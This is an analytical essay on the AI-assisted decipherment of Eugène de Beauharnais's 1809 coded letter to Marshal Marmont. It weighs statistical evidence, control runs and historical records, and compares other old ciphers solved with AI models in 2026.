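French letters are far from random, and someone who knows the preceding words can often guess the next one. On average a letter therefore carries only about 1.4 bits of new information instead of 4.7. The difference of about 3.3 bits is the *redundancy* of the language. Because 2^3.3 is about 10, each further unit of text eliminates roughly nine in ten of the wrong keys that have survived so far. Starting from 10²¹⁹ keys, that leaves about one after some 220 units:

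155 × 4.7 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 221

The letter is nearly six times as long as that. By the same reasoning, the expected number of wrong keys that would turn all 1,300 units into sensible French is about 10⁻¹⁰⁷².

This estimate assumes that every sign stands for one letter. Word-signs and nulls give the solver more freedom, so the solver needs more text. The table repeats the sum for larger sets of choices. (The 1,000 words in the last row are a deliberately generous assumption. Church found only 29 word-signs in the letter.)

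| What a sign may stand for | Choices | Bits per sign | Units needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 26 letters | 26 | 4.7 | 221 |
| A letter, one of 29 words, a doubled S or nothing | 57 | 5.8 | 274 |
| A letter, one of 1,000 words, a doubled S or nothing | 1,028 | 10.0 | 470 |

Even these figures are somewhat too low. A word-sign inserts a whole French word, so only the joins with its neighbours can look wrong, and a null adds no evidence. The search program also examined no more than five letters at a time, so it missed most of the grammar and all of the meaning. But the 1,300 units in the last row would still be enough if each supplied only 1.2 bits of evidence instead of 3.3.

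Codebreakers have solved texts much closer to the limit. The unicity distance in English for the Playfair cipher, which enciphers letters in pairs, is about 23 letters by one estimate. George Lasry solved a 50-letter Playfair challenge on the day it appeared, and in 2019 Magnus Ekhall solved one with 28 letters.

### Signs that occur once or twice

The calculation treats every wrong key as if it produced random letters, but a key with 154 correct values and one mistake produces almost exactly the right text. The mistake is obvious if the sign with the wrong value occurs fifty times, but if it occurs only once, the text may read just as well as it would with the correct value.

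In the made-up phrase *ils ·ont à Salzburg*, the dot stands for an unidentified sign. It could be S, giving "they are at Salzburg", or V, giving "they are going to Salzburg". Both are good French and would be normal in a military briefing. If the same sign also appears in *ca·alerie*, it has to be V. Sometimes a single occurrence is enough. If the clerk used a sign for K only in *Klagenfurt*, the other nine letters would identify it.

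The phrase "essentially zero chance" is right about a completely different reading of the letter, but too strong if an "incorrect key" includes one with a few wrong entries. Church accepts that a few entries may be wrong, since he lists five signs that could have other values. Antipov reports that these might slightly change individual words but not the general meaning. If each of the five signs occurs only once, as The News International says, they make up less than 0.4% of the letter.

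Two of the uncertain readings are *sa Majesté* (His Majesty) and *canailles* (rabble). *Sa Majesté* comes near the beginning, where Eugène refers to his earlier letters. These contained the orders that "sa Majesté m'a chargé de vous donner" (His Majesty instructed me to give you), in the French that Linternaute quotes from Church's transcription. Tant's word list has *sa Majesté* as a single entry, so one sign for the whole phrase would be normal. The sign should refer to someone who could give Eugène instructions. *L'Empereur* would fit equally well and refer to the same man. *Le ministre* would change who issued the earlier orders, but not the armies' positions.

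The word *canailles* appears in the advice to Marmont not to be intimidated by "quelques troupes ou un rassemblement de canailles" (a few troops or a gathering of rabble). If one sign stands for the whole word, *paysans* (peasants) or *brigands* would make equally good sense. If the clerk spelled the word out and only one letter is in doubt, far fewer words would fit. The advice is the same whichever word is right, though *canailles* is more contemptuous than *paysans*.

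This word matters more to historians than *sa Majesté* does, because the printed text of an order from Napoleon breaks off just before the corresponding word. Anyone who uses the letter to guess what Napoleon wrote there is relying on one of the least certain signs in the key.

### The control run

The search program learned the patterns of French partly from Marmont's own memoirs, which might have given it an unfair advantage. Church therefore repeated the search without the memoirs or other Napoleonic-era texts, and Antipov reports that the program produced the same reading.

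The concern was that the program had chosen a wrong key because it produced familiar text. A general's memoirs are likely to mention the same towns, units and people as his letters. If they often mention Laybach (now Ljubljana), for example, the sequences LAYBA, AYBAC and YBACH become fairly common in the program's counts, and the program favours keys that produce the name, even wrong ones. Without the memoirs, these sequences are rare or absent, so the program is less likely to choose keys that produce them. If *Laybach* still appears, the evidence for its letters must come from other parts of the text.

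According to La Presse de Tunisie, the deciphered letter gives Laybach, Klagenfurt, Villach and Salzburg as Austrian positions. When a program scores text by its resemblance to French novels, the scoring does little to favor these names, so they are better evidence for the key than an equally long stretch of ordinary French.

The memoirs could not have done much harm. Five-letter sequences are too short even for the name *Marmont*, so the program could not have copied a sentence from them, although they could have made it slightly more likely to produce certain names.

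The second search used the same transcription, so any misread signs would affect both runs. A stricter control would also leave out Tant's 33 values and test whether the program finds them. There is already good indirect evidence that these values belong to this cipher. They fix a third of the units, so if most of them were wrong, no choice of values for the other signs could turn the whole text into French.

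The control run also doesn't show what Astra had already learned in training. Napoleon's order to Eugène has been in print since the nineteenth century and may well have been in the training data, along with many other letters from the period. Church could remove these texts from the program's frequency counts, but could not remove anything the model had learned from them.

The search program had no access to Astra's memory, but Astra also read the plate, proposed the word-signs and decided doubtful cases. If its memory included what Napoleon had told Eugène to write, that may have biased its reading of faint marks toward certain armies and places.

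Recalling a text from memory could hardly have produced a false letter, because a remembered text would have to fit the same 1,145 repeated units as any other, and would fail in the same way if it were wrong. Codebreakers also regularly guess at the contents of a message, and a guess can come from memory as long as it works throughout the text. But if a rare sign or a blurred mark allowed more than one reading and Astra picked the one that matched the known history, a historian can't count that match as independent confirmation.

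Michael Rowe, a historian at King's College London, compared the letter to the Rosetta Stone and spoke of testing AI on a letter whose content is already known. Such a letter is a good test only if the model has not used the known content to find the answer. One way to check would be to have someone who has not seen the solution transcribe the plate, then run an ordinary search program on that transcription without a language model.

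### What the released files let others check

To regenerate the French text, the script that Church released has to go through the transcription, look up each sign in the key and write out what it stands for.

Anyone can apply the key to the transcription and confirm that it produces the French text. If Church had quietly corrected a sentence by hand, the result would differ from the text he published. The key also shows whether each sign has a single value. A fixed table prevents a solver from reading the same sign as A in one row and E in another, which could make almost any text readable.

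Linternaute remarks that a decipherment by an AI is not historical proof. For most of the letter, though, it makes little difference that an AI found the key, because people can apply it themselves and see whether it works.

The script can't detect a misread sign, because it starts from the transcription. Someone has to compare the transcription with the plate to find one. Most misreadings would already have shown up as misspelled words, but some produce a different valid word. The letter is largely a list of armies and their sizes. If a blurred sign for D were read as the sign for S, *dix mille hommes* (ten thousand men) would become *six mille hommes* (six thousand men), and readers would have no reason to suspect an error.

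A full comparison means checking 1,300 small, blurry signs, but a sample would be useful too. If a person checks 100 randomly chosen signs and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 3%, which is about 39 signs in the whole letter. They would have to do this without looking at the French text, which might influence what they see.

A checker can examine the transcription and the key separately, which makes it possible to trace an error in the final text to either the transcription or the decipherment. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, a case study of encrypted postcards that used GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, also divides the work into transcribing the image and deciphering the result.

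The published French has a few rough places worth checking first. Linternaute quotes the phrase "la position d'armées françaises et alliées", where *des armées* would be more natural. The sentence about the rabble begins "Vous ne devez" (you must not) but lacks the *pas* that would normally complete the negative. The English version in Ammon News's *AI decodes 217-year-old Napoleonic letter in 6 hours* (2026) has "the army [of] Friuli", with brackets around a word that the French text apparently lacks.

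The clerk may have made these slips, which would be understandable in a letter of 1,300 signs, or Astra may have missed or misread something on the plate. The slips are also some evidence that Astra didn't make the letter up, because a language model inventing a fluent letter would probably have included the *pas*.

### Tomokiyo's review

The reports name only one outside expert who checked the solution, Satoshi Tomokiyo, whose list of unsolved ciphers had led Church to the letter. Tomokiyo is well qualified to judge it. Cipherbrain describes him as one of the main proofreaders of *Codebreaking: A Practical Guide*, by Klaus Schmeh and Elonka Dunin. He also worked with George Lasry and Norbert Biermann on the lost letters of Mary, Queen of Scots.

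He knew that AI models can produce worthless solutions. In November 2025 he wrote a blog post about Kryptos, a sculpture at CIA headquarters with a coded passage of 97 characters that was still unsolved. The post is on the blog page that opens with Cryptiana's *An Imperial Diplomat Resists Updating Ciphers (1646)* (2026). The sculptor, Jim Sanborn, had received tens of thousands of supposed solutions, with "meaningless" AI-generated ones adding to the number, and had begun charging $50 to look at each.

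A coherent decryption is much weaker evidence of a correct solution for Kryptos than for the Marmont letter. Sanborn had not revealed the encryption method, so a solver could choose both the method and the key, with only 97 characters to test them against. The type of cipher in the Marmont letter was known, and the letter has more than thirteen times as many units.

Antipov reports that Tomokiyo reviewed Church's solution, then moved the letter out of the unsolved ciphers and corrected its date from 1807 to 1809. The News International also says that the entry is now marked as solved. La Presse de Tunisie and Imperatrice (2026), in *Il déchiffre une lettre de 217 ans adressée à un général*, both attribute the news of the review to Church, though Imperatrice mentions only "a specialist". The changed entry is better evidence of Tomokiyo's opinion than Church's account, because Tomokiyo runs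 the list.

Tomokiyo sometimes has stronger evidence when he updates an entry, as he did in February 2026 for a 1574 letter from Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark. Its coded paragraph may have been too short to solve by analysis, but Sergey Ryabov found a 1578 letter from Danzay with the decipherment in the margin and, according to Cryptiana, reconstructed the cipher from it. No one has found a similar decoded letter in Eugène's cipher, so the Marmont key can be judged only by how well it works.

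La Presse de Tunisie doesn't explain how Tomokiyo examined the solution. An experienced codebreaker could check fairly quickly that the key is consistent and produces good French, but comparing every sign with the plate would take much longer. His approval is therefore strong evidence for the key as a whole, but weaker evidence for any particular word or number.

Journalists did not add a second review. AFP interviewed Cécile Pierrot, a cryptographer at Inria, the French research institute for digital science, for its story in Blick, but quoted her only about her own project on coded correspondence.

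A letter that William Perwich sent from the court of Louis XIV on 9 April 1670 was tested more thoroughly. In *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years*, Selman describes setting it as a public challenge in August 2025 and receiving two solutions by email in late September. One came from Matthew Brown, working alone, and the other from Lasry, Biermann and Tomokiyo. Both made sense and included court gossip that the Venetian ambassador had reported on the same day.

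Two solvers who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Tomokiyo was one of the solvers in the Perwich case, but for the Marmont letter he reviewed Church's finished solution. Someone who transcribed the plate again and searched for the key independently could catch errors that Church's second search would have repeated, especially in the rare signs.

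## The decoded text compared with letters and events of 1809

The coded part of the Marmont letter begins in the middle of Eugène's sentence about his earlier letters. He then tells Marmont where the French and allied armies are, naming each commander and usually giving the number of men. Себелева (2026) translates his list in *«Не бойтесь этого сброда»*, an article for the Russian magazine Vokrug Sveta. The table gives the first five entries, with the commanders' surnames added.

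| Commander | Troops | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Duke of Danzig (Marshal Lefebvre) | 40,000 Bavarians | Munich and Passau |
| Prince Poniatowski | 30,000 Poles | On the Vistula, threatening Cracow |
| Prince of Ponte-Corvo (Marshal Bernadotte) | The Saxon army | In front of Dresden |
| Duke of Auerstädt (Marshal Davout) | 80,000 French | Bayreuth |
| Duke of Rivoli (Marshal Masséna) | 60,000 men | Ulm and Donauwörth |

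Eugène next lists General Oudinot, with an elite corps of 40,000. These forces add up to 250,000 men, not counting the Saxons, for whom he gives no number. He also includes Italy, where he commanded the French army himself.

The positions form an arc around Austria, from the Vistula in the north-east through Saxony and Bavaria to Friuli, the corner of Italy next to the Austrian border. Marmont's small force in Dalmatia was at the southern end.

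Eugène wrote that the Russians were also marching against Austria. In Рябинина's summary, he said Austria would soon come under attack from all sides at once. In his own words, it "court à sa perte" (is rushing to its ruin). He named towns where the Austrians were gathering, including Laybach, Klagenfurt, Villach and Salzburg. Once Marmont had the order to march, he was not to let a few troops or a gathering of rabble intimidate him.

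Church told Live Science that a wrong key could hardly produce historically consistent text, referring to comparisons with other records. Napoleon's letters show what he wanted Eugène to write, and the events of the 1809 campaign show how much of it was true. The letters are the better test of the key, because a correct key reproduces what Eugène wrote even where he was wrong.

### Napoleon's order of 16 March

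Church quotes Napoleon's instruction that the information should go "dans une lettre chiffrée et par un officier intelligent" (in a coded letter and by an intelligent officer). The next table compares the parts of the order given in the reports with what Eugène sent.

| Point | Napoleon to Eugène | Eugène to Marmont |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A letter in cipher | One plain line, then 24 rows of cipher |
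| Subject | Where the French and allied armies stood | The position of the French and allied armies |
| Contents | A list of armies with their strengths | The same armies in the same order, with similar figures |
| Advice | Beat the enemy in front of you, and don't let a small force hold you up | Don't let a few troops or a gathering of rabble intimidate you |
| Delivery | By an intelligent officer | No officer named in the published extracts |

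Linternaute compares the two lists, and Antipov also finds that Eugène followed the order almost exactly. Church writes, slightly more carefully, that the letter Napoleon ordered, "or one written to exactly that order", survives. Eugène might have sent more than one version, just as Berthier sent more than one copy of his dispatch in 1813.

The matching order of the six armies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Eugène's order is a natural one. He puts the three allied armies first and the three French ones second, and within each group the numbers he gives go down, from 40,000 to 30,000 and then from 80,000 through 60,000 to 40,000. Two staff officers who sorted the same armies this way would produce the same list without seeing each other's work, so a match is more likely than the 1 in 720 (6!) chance for a random order.

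The figures are more useful, because they can expose errors in the reading. A single misread sign could turn *dix mille* into *six mille*, but it could not explain a wrong strength in this list. The clerk could hardly write 40 in digits, because two-digit numbers were signs in the cipher, and Tant's list of word-signs contains no numbers. The clerk therefore probably spelled them out as *trente*, *quarante*, *soixante* and *quatre-vingt*. Even the two most similar, *quarante* and *soixante*, differ in their first four letters, so for each wrong strength Astra would have had to misread four signs in a row and still produce another French number.

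If Eugène's figure for an army differs from Napoleon's, the difference is therefore more likely to come from Eugène or his clerk than from the decipherment. Eugène may have had newer information or rounded the number. Figures described as "similar" may include a few such differences.

Readers can use the printed order to repeat the comparison without relying on Church or the press. Judging by its date, the order should be in the eighteenth volume of *Correspondance de Napoléon 1er*, the edition of Napoleon's letters that his nephew Napoleon III commissioned. That volume, published in 1865, covers 19 October 1808 to 13 May 1809. The order may also be in the ten-volume collection of Eugène's memoirs and correspondence that Albert Du Casse published between 1858 and 1860.

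Marmont's memoirs are a less likely source for the order, because Napoleon addressed it to Eugène. They could be more useful for finding the three letters that Eugène mentions in the plain line. The third volume of *Mémoires du maréchal Marmont, duc de Raguse* (1857 edition) opens with Marmont's arrival at Ragusa in 1806. A dated copy of any of these letters, in the memoirs or in an archive, would confirm the month without relying on the cipher.

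Astra may have seen the printed order in training, which weakens the match as evidence for the key. The match is still good evidence that Eugène was carrying out this particular order, because that conclusion depends on what the whole letter says rather than on a few doubtful signs.

### The word missing from the printed order

In one sentence of the order, Napoleon tells Marmont to beat the enemy in front of him and not let a small force pin down his corps. The printed text, as La Presse de Tunisie quotes it, omits the last word of that sentence, which ends "par une poignée de…" (by a handful of…).

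Eugène's version has no gap. He warns Marmont against "quelques troupes ou un rassemblement de canailles". If *canailles* also belongs in the gap, Napoleon wrote "une poignée de canailles", a handful of rabble. The phrase is good French and would suit his style, but Eugène's wording doesn't prove that Napoleon used it.

But Eugène reworded Napoleon's sentence. Napoleon mentions one group of opponents, a handful (*poignée*) of something, while Eugène mentions two, *quelques troupes* and *un rassemblement*. Eugène replaced *poignée*, the word just before the gap, so he could have replaced the missing word too. Both La Presse de Tunisie and Antipov call his sentence a paraphrase and say it doesn't prove what Napoleon wrote.

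At least three histories would produce the same two texts:

| Napoleon's word | What Eugène did | What the editor did |
|---|---|---|
| *canailles* | Kept it | Cut it as too rude |
| Something coarser | Replaced it with *canailles* | Cut it as too rude |
| A word nobody could read in the surviving copy | Read it in his own copy and kept or changed it | Marked the gap |

The second explanation is at least as plausible as the first. *Canaille* is an insult, but it was mild enough for nineteenth-century publishers to print, so an editor had little reason to remove it. Eugène did have a reason to tone down a coarse word, because he was writing officially to a general and his clerk had to encipher what he wrote.

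If the gap is in the 1865 edition, it would fit the way its editors worked. The commission in charge of the later volumes, led by Napoleon's nephew Prince Napoléon, openly stated that it was publishing what the emperor would have wanted the public to see. It would have had an obvious reason to leave out a crude remark about the enemy.

Only a better text of the order, such as the letter Eugène received or a copy from Napoleon's office, can settle the question. If that text contained *canailles*, it would support one of the least certain readings in the key, because Astra could not have taken the word from a printed text that lacked it. A different word would not weaken the key, since Eugène was free to choose his own wording.

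The decipherment does add the sense of the missing phrase. Eugène took the noun, whatever it was, to mean opponents who hardly counted as soldiers. Before the decipherment, a reader could have completed the sentence with a neutral word such as *hommes* (men), which would make the enemy few but not contemptible. A neutral word is now less likely, though Eugène may have added some of the contempt himself.

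### Why the letter belongs to March 1809

In the uncoded line, Eugène describes the 8th, 14th and 20th as "courant" ("of the current month"), so he wrote this letter after the one of the 20th and before the month ended. A historian needs the deciphered text to determine the month and year.

La Presse de Tunisie reports that the comparison with Napoleon's correspondence corrected the year from 1807 to 1809. The commanders' titles independently rule out 1807. Lefebvre earned the title Duke of Danzig by capturing that city in May 1807, so Eugène could not have used it in March, when the siege was only beginning. Davout and Masséna did not become dukes until 1808, so the letter cannot date from later in 1807 either.

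The titles also give a latest date for the letter. Eugène calls Oudinot a general, and Napoleon made Oudinot and Marmont marshals on 12 July 1809. The letter must have been written between the first half of 1808 and that day.

The political situation narrows this further. Napoleon assembled his army in southern Germany only after he came back from Spain in January 1809. Eugène describes the armies as in position and expects Marmont to receive the order to march at some later time, so the fighting has not started. Each clue excludes part of the remaining period:

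| Clue | Dates it excludes |
|---|---|
| Davout and Masséna are dukes | Before 1808 |
| The army is back in southern Germany | Before early 1809 |
| Eugène is carrying out the order of 16 March | Before 16 March 1809 |
| The Bavarians hold Munich, and the war has not begun | After 10 April 1809 |
| He has already written on the 20th of the month | The 1st to the 19th of any month |

The only dates left are the last days of March 1809, most likely the 21st to the 31st. An April date doesn't fit because Eugène would have been writing after the 20th, and by then Austria had been at war for ten days and its troops had occupied Munich.

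The six-day gaps between Eugène's earlier letters slightly suggest 26 March as the date within those eleven days. This is fifteen days before the Austrians invaded Bavaria on 10 April, close to the two weeks that Church gives. But three letters are too few to establish a routine, and Eugène could have written on any day when he had news. The order had left Paris on the 16th and needed several days to reach him in Italy, which also fits a letter in the last third of the month.

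The sheet that ARCSI hosts also gives the year 1809. That is a weaker clue, because it dates the code, which two correspondents could use for several years. But it comes from Tant, so a mistake in Church's decipherment could not have affected it.

The dating somewhat supports the reading, since clues from different parts of the text point to the same few days. If Astra had made up a plausible briefing from historical facts, it could easily have used a title granted a year later or placed an army somewhere it had already left. The dating does little to confirm individual signs, because *duc de Rivoli* would still be recognisable with a wrong letter.

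### What Eugène got right and wrong

Antipov describes the letter as a mixture of fairly accurate information about the enemy and a political message. The accurate information concerns the Austrian positions, which fit the April offensive well.

Eugène's list included the starting points of the Austrian army that invaded Italy in April under Archduke John. One corps assembled around Klagenfurt and Villach, in Carinthia behind the mountain passes into Friuli, and another around Laybach, on the road from Vienna to the Adriatic. John led both corps into Italy and beat Eugène at Sacile on 16 April. On the same day an Austrian division that had started from Salzburg entered Munich.

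The match shows that French intelligence was good, but the French could have guessed these towns without spies. They were the main places on the roads to Italy and southern Bavaria, and an Austrian army heading for either would naturally gather there. The match is better evidence for the date than for the key. It supports spring 1809 over 1807, when Austria was at peace and had no offensive to prepare. The spelling of the names supports the key, whether or not any Austrians were in those towns.

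The statement about Russia was false. Tsar Alexander was Napoleon's ally and had promised at Erfurt in October 1808 to side with France if Austria attacked, but no Russian army was marching against Austria in March. A Russian army entered Austrian Galicia only in early June, nearly two months into the war, and hardly fought.

Napoleon knew that the claim was premature. Antipov reports that a few days before Eugène wrote, Napoleon had ordered his people to spread the idea that the Russians were about to move, although he did not yet know whether they would. Such a rumour might make Vienna hesitate, but it is odd to find it in a coded letter to a French general, which nobody in Vienna was supposed to read. Eugène may have believed it, or simply passed on what Napoleon wanted people to hear. It also suited the letter's purpose, which according to Linternaute was probably in part to reassure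 an isolated commander.

Some of the allied strengths also look too high. Eugène gives Lefebvre 40,000 Bavarians, but Lefebvre had about 30,000 at the start of the campaign. The gap is larger for the Poles. Poniatowski faced the Austrian invasion in April with roughly 15,000 men, half of Eugène's figure of 30,000. The higher figure is close to the strength of the whole army of the Duchy of Warsaw, the Polish state Napoleon created in 1807, but some of its regiments were in Spain and others in fortresses. Eugène may have passed on a paper strength that included troops who were not present.

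When the war began, Poniatowski could not threaten Cracow, which then belonged to Austria. He fought at Raszyn on 19 April against an army about twice the size of his own and had to give up Warsaw. He then marched south into Austrian Galicia and entered Cracow in July.

Eugène names the Saxons' commander and location but gives no troop strength that could be wrong. Čapo (2025), in *Events of the Franco-Austrian War of 1809 in Relation to Pressburg*, writes that Saxons formed most of the Grande Armée's IX Corps, which occupied the area around what is now Bratislava after the armistice. Čapo's account draws on the diaries of Saxon officers in the Dresden archives, which are independent of the cipher. It confirms that Saxony fought for Napoleon in 1809, but not where its army was in March.

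These errors don't cast doubt on the key. If Eugène wrote *trente mille* for an army of 15,000, the correct key must produce *trente mille*. Adjusting the key's values until the numbers agreed with modern histories would make the decoded text less faithful to the letter.

The letter's errors also help to show where its information came from. When two texts share a mistake, one has usually taken it from the other or both have used the same source. Scholars use this rule to work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from which. Napoleon's figures are similar to Eugène's, so the inflated strengths are probably in the order too, and the story of the Russian advance also came from Napoleon. These errors link the letter to what Napoleon was telling people in March 1809 more closely than the correct position of an army could, because an accurate report might have come from anyone.

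Astra is unlikely to have filled doubtful places from general knowledge of the war, because the result would probably have been closer to what historians now write, that the Russians were inactive and the Poles outnumbered. The decoded text gives Napoleon's version instead, though Astra could still have drawn on the printed order.

### Marmont's march

The letter was a briefing that told Marmont to wait for an order to march. Sebeleva's article moves directly from his receiving the information to his joining Napoleon's main army, fighting at Wagram and becoming a marshal, a sequence that took more than three months. Readers might therefore think the letter set off what he did next.

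Marmont first had to get out of Dalmatia. An Austrian force of about 8,000 under General Stoichevich faced him, including many militia and troops from the military border. This was the kind of opponent Napoleon had worried about, smaller than Marmont's own force and partly irregular. It did delay Marmont, whose attack at the end of April failed to break through.

By the middle of May, Napoleon had defeated Archduke Charles in Bavaria, and Archduke John was retreating from Italy with Eugène pursuing him. Marmont attacked again on 16 May, captured Stoichevich and fought his way north through Croatia. He reached the port of Fiume, now Rijeka, on 28 May and entered Laybach on 3 June.

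Marmont's arrival at Laybach confirms very little, although Antipov counts it among the later events that confirmed some of the letter's information. Marmont was marching from Dalmatia to Vienna, and Laybach was on his route whether or not Austrian troops had gathered there in March. Another French general, Macdonald, had already captured the town in May. John's advance into Italy is much better evidence that Eugène had been right about Laybach.

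From there Marmont went on through Graz to the Danube and reached the main army in time for the Battle of Wagram on 5 and 6 July, where his corps was mostly in reserve. A few days later, after the pursuit of the Austrians to Znaim, Napoleon made him, Macdonald and Oudinot marshals. Soldiers joked that Marmont owed his promotion to his friendship with Napoleon, while Macdonald was France's choice and Oudinot the army's.

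Marmont's campaign can't be used to check the key, because Eugène wrote before it began. It can only be used to check his forecast, which was moderately accurate. Austria lost the war, as Eugène predicted, but it attacked first instead of waiting to be attacked from all sides, and in May Archduke Charles beat Napoleon at Aspern, outside Vienna. Under the October peace treaty, Austria lost Laybach, Villach and Salzburg but kept Klagenfurt. Napoleon combined Laybach and Villach with Dalmatia and other lands on the Adriatic to form the Illyrian Provinces, and appointed Marmont to govern them from Laybach.

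## Other old ciphers read with AI in 2026

By October 2026, people had solved dozens of old ciphers with AI models, including the Marmont letter. In the AFP interview that The Straits Times published, Tomokiyo said AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. Some solvers described their work in enough detail to compare it with Church's. The cases differ most in how much the solver knew at the start.

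### A known word and a known key

Church got his idea from a post about an Enigma message of 10 July 1941, which codebreakers call MVUEH. Carter Leffer had broken it with GPT-6 Astra and asked Frode Weierud, a cryptanalyst who publishes unbroken Enigma messages on his website, to check the result. Weierud (2026) reports in *The MVUEH Break* that Leffer's only instruction to the model was to see whether it could break any of these messages. Astra picked one, wrote an Enigma simulator and a software version of the Bombe (the machine Allied codebreakers used against Enigma), and found the key in two days.

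MVUEH has only 82 letters, and Enigma's rotating wheels changed the substitution after every letter, so letter counts are no help. Codebreakers start from a guessed word, or *crib*, and look for machine settings that would turn it into the coded letters. Astra suspected that MVUEH was related to another message from the same day, which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017, and chose an unusually good crib, the place name Rosenow written twice.

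The fourteen-letter crib ROSENOWROSENOW could start at 69 places in the message. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so a place is impossible if any letter of the crib lines up with the same letter in the coded text. A wrong place has a (25/26)¹⁴, or about 58%, chance of passing this test, which leaves roughly 40 places to try. For each place, there are 60 ways to choose and order three wheels out of five, and 17,576 starting positions. That makes about 42 million combinations, which is not many for a modern computer. The Bombe works out the machine's plug connections from the crib.

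The solution also suggests why earlier attempts failed. Everyone had been using a transcription with several errors, and the left-hand wheel moved at the 72nd letter, which makes the message harder to break. That wheel moves only about once in 650 letters, so the chance of it moving during an 82-letter message is about one in eight. Enigma itself was not the main obstacle. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge says in TechRepublic's *Oxford Professor Says WWII’s Enigma Code 'Wouldn't Stand a Chance'* that it "would not remotely be a match" for modern systems.

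Weierud saw at once that the key was right. The plaintext is almost the same as that of the message Shovkoplyas broke, and Astra expected a related text, but the crib supplied only 14 of the 82 letters. The machine settings produced the other 68, including the misspelling *Btte* for *Bitte* (please), which a solver copying the other message would have had no reason to introduce.

Weierud writes that Astra did all this "entirely on its own", but he hasn't seen all the logs. In those he has seen, there are references to two files in the German federal archives that are not on his website, and he doesn't know how the model found them. In a comment under Schneier's *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), he doubts that the files mattered to the break. He also reports there that on 20 September someone used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to break a second message, 63 letters long and dated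 31 July 1941, again with a crib, this time a signature that often appears in such messages. Actu Alt Plus' *Enigma* (2026) counted twelve texts that were still unbroken after MVUEH.

The key to a German radio message of 27 November 1918 was already in print, so no crib was needed to read it. The Germans had encrypted the message with a system called ADFGVX, which works in two steps. The clerk uses a table of 36 squares to replace each character with a pair of letters drawn from A, D, F, G, V and X. Then he writes the result in rows under a keyword and copies it out column by column, in the alphabetical order of the keyword's letters. This separates the two letters of each pair, so an outsider can't simply count how often each pair appears.

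The blogger prinz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* that the model solved the message with the keyword TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG (troop movement). Historians knew this key, but the Germans introduced it on 9 December, twelve days after the message. According to Astra, earlier attempts failed because nobody expected the key so soon. If so, a solver could have read the message by trying every known key, regardless of date.

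The German text reports that an English cruiser has arrived at Sevastopol and that an Allied squadron will follow on the 26th. Astra compared this with the log of HMS Canterbury, which records the cruiser's arrival on 24 November and the squadron's on the 26th. The squadron's date is the better evidence, because the cruiser's date is garbled in the decoded text. Only the 4 is readable, so the other digit had to come from the log. Oddly, the message was sent a day after the squadron arrived, though it describes the arrival as still to come. Perhaps someone drafted it earlier. The blogger doesn't give the prompt or the running time, and knows of no earlier solution but doesn't rule one out.

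In both cases, as with Tant's table, earlier codebreakers had done much of the work. Astra connected their results with a text that nobody had managed to read.

### A key inside a book

Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, had less to start from when it solved a cipher by the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart. His *Logopandecteision* of 1653 ends with a couplet he called the Cyphral Distich, made up of two lines of 32 numbers each. Jaff (2026) published the solution in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* for Vals AI, a company that tests AI models.

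Fable linked the cipher to the 32 numbered petitions just before it, whereas earlier solvers had looked for an alphabet in which each number stood for a letter. The first number in a line gives the position of a word in the first petition, and the initial of that word is the deciphered letter. The second number refers to the second petition, and so on. The first line begins 5, 3, 27, 38, which gives O, G, O and D. The couplet is a prayer asking God to support the exiled Charles II and give him supreme power over the country. Its lines end in *and* and *land*.

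Jaff asked Fable for an unsolved cipher, ruling out the hardest famous ones and any with many plausible answers. The prompt also included some encouragement, such as a suggestion to read about the model's successes in mathematics. Fable looked over several problems before it found this one. The solution took 44 minutes, without further input from Jaff.

This solution is easier to check than the Marmont key because the solver has almost nothing to adjust. Once the rule is fixed, the book determines all 64 letters. If each letter supplies about 3.3 bits of evidence, the figure used above for French, a wrong rule would produce sensible English less than once in 10⁶³ tries. The lines also rhyme, as a couplet should, and Urquhart's royalism supports the reading.

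The doubts concern whether the cipher dates from 1653. Fable's solution works with an 1834 edition, but the British Library's copy of the 1653 book doesn't contain the cipher. An editor could therefore have added it almost two centuries later, in which case the solution would be correct but the cipher would be attributed to the wrong author. However, kjfriedo, in *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém*, points to another 1653 copy, in the National Library of Scotland, that has the complete cipher. The printer apparently produced two versions of the last pages, and nobody has established which came first. David Oranchak, who helped solve one of the Zodiac Killer's ciphers in 2020, wrote in a November comment on Schneier on Security (2026) that the solution appears correct, though he had traced the cipher only to the 1834 edition.

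Fable also proposed a less secure reading of a longer cipher in Urquhart's *The Jewel* (1652), with 285 numbers that refer to pages instead of petitions. Of the 275 positions that Fable could read, 231 give the right letter exactly, and the other 44 need a shift of one to three words. Fable attributed the shifts to causes such as hyphenated words, but a solver who may move up to three words in either direction has up to seven initials to choose from. Nine letters make no sense, and every page reference from the 159th number on is off by one.

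In September kjfriedo compared the most difficult stretch with scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow and found the same nine unreadable letters, so the gap was not an error in the digital text that Fable used. The page numbers in that copy are continuous, so a missing page can't explain the shift either, but a mistake by Urquhart or his printer might.

### A search without a partial key

The other case closest in method to the Marmont letter is a letter of April 1542 from Cardinal Alessandro Farnese, head of the papal secretariat, to the Pope's ambassador in Spain. George Lasry set it as a public challenge in July 2019. The challenge page still showed no solutions on 16 September 2026, when Klee (2026) published the key in *The Farnese letter*.

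The cipher is written in digits with no consistent gaps between them. Some letters have a one-digit code and others a two-digit code, so the solver doesn't know where one code ends and the next begins. The first ten digits are 7345749035. If any digit or pair of digits could be a code, there would be 89 ways to divide them. The correct division is 73-4-57-4-9-03-5, which reads *dopo la* (after the), with 9 as a null.

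Klee's program therefore ran two searches, one inside the other. The outer search changed the key, much as Church's did. For each trial key, the inner search looked for the best way to divide the digits into codes. The program scored the results against Italian text totaling 4.9 million letters, mostly from Renaissance authors such as Machiavelli. About 15% of the text came from a volume with letters of the Farnese secretariat, which raises the same concern as Marmont's memoirs. The volume doesn't include this letter, so the program couldn't have copied the answer from it.

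Klee also guessed that the clerk would leave out H and write double letters as single ones, and adapted the Italian texts to match. The solution confirmed both guesses, as the letter has *tute* for *tutte* (all) and the cipher has no code for H.

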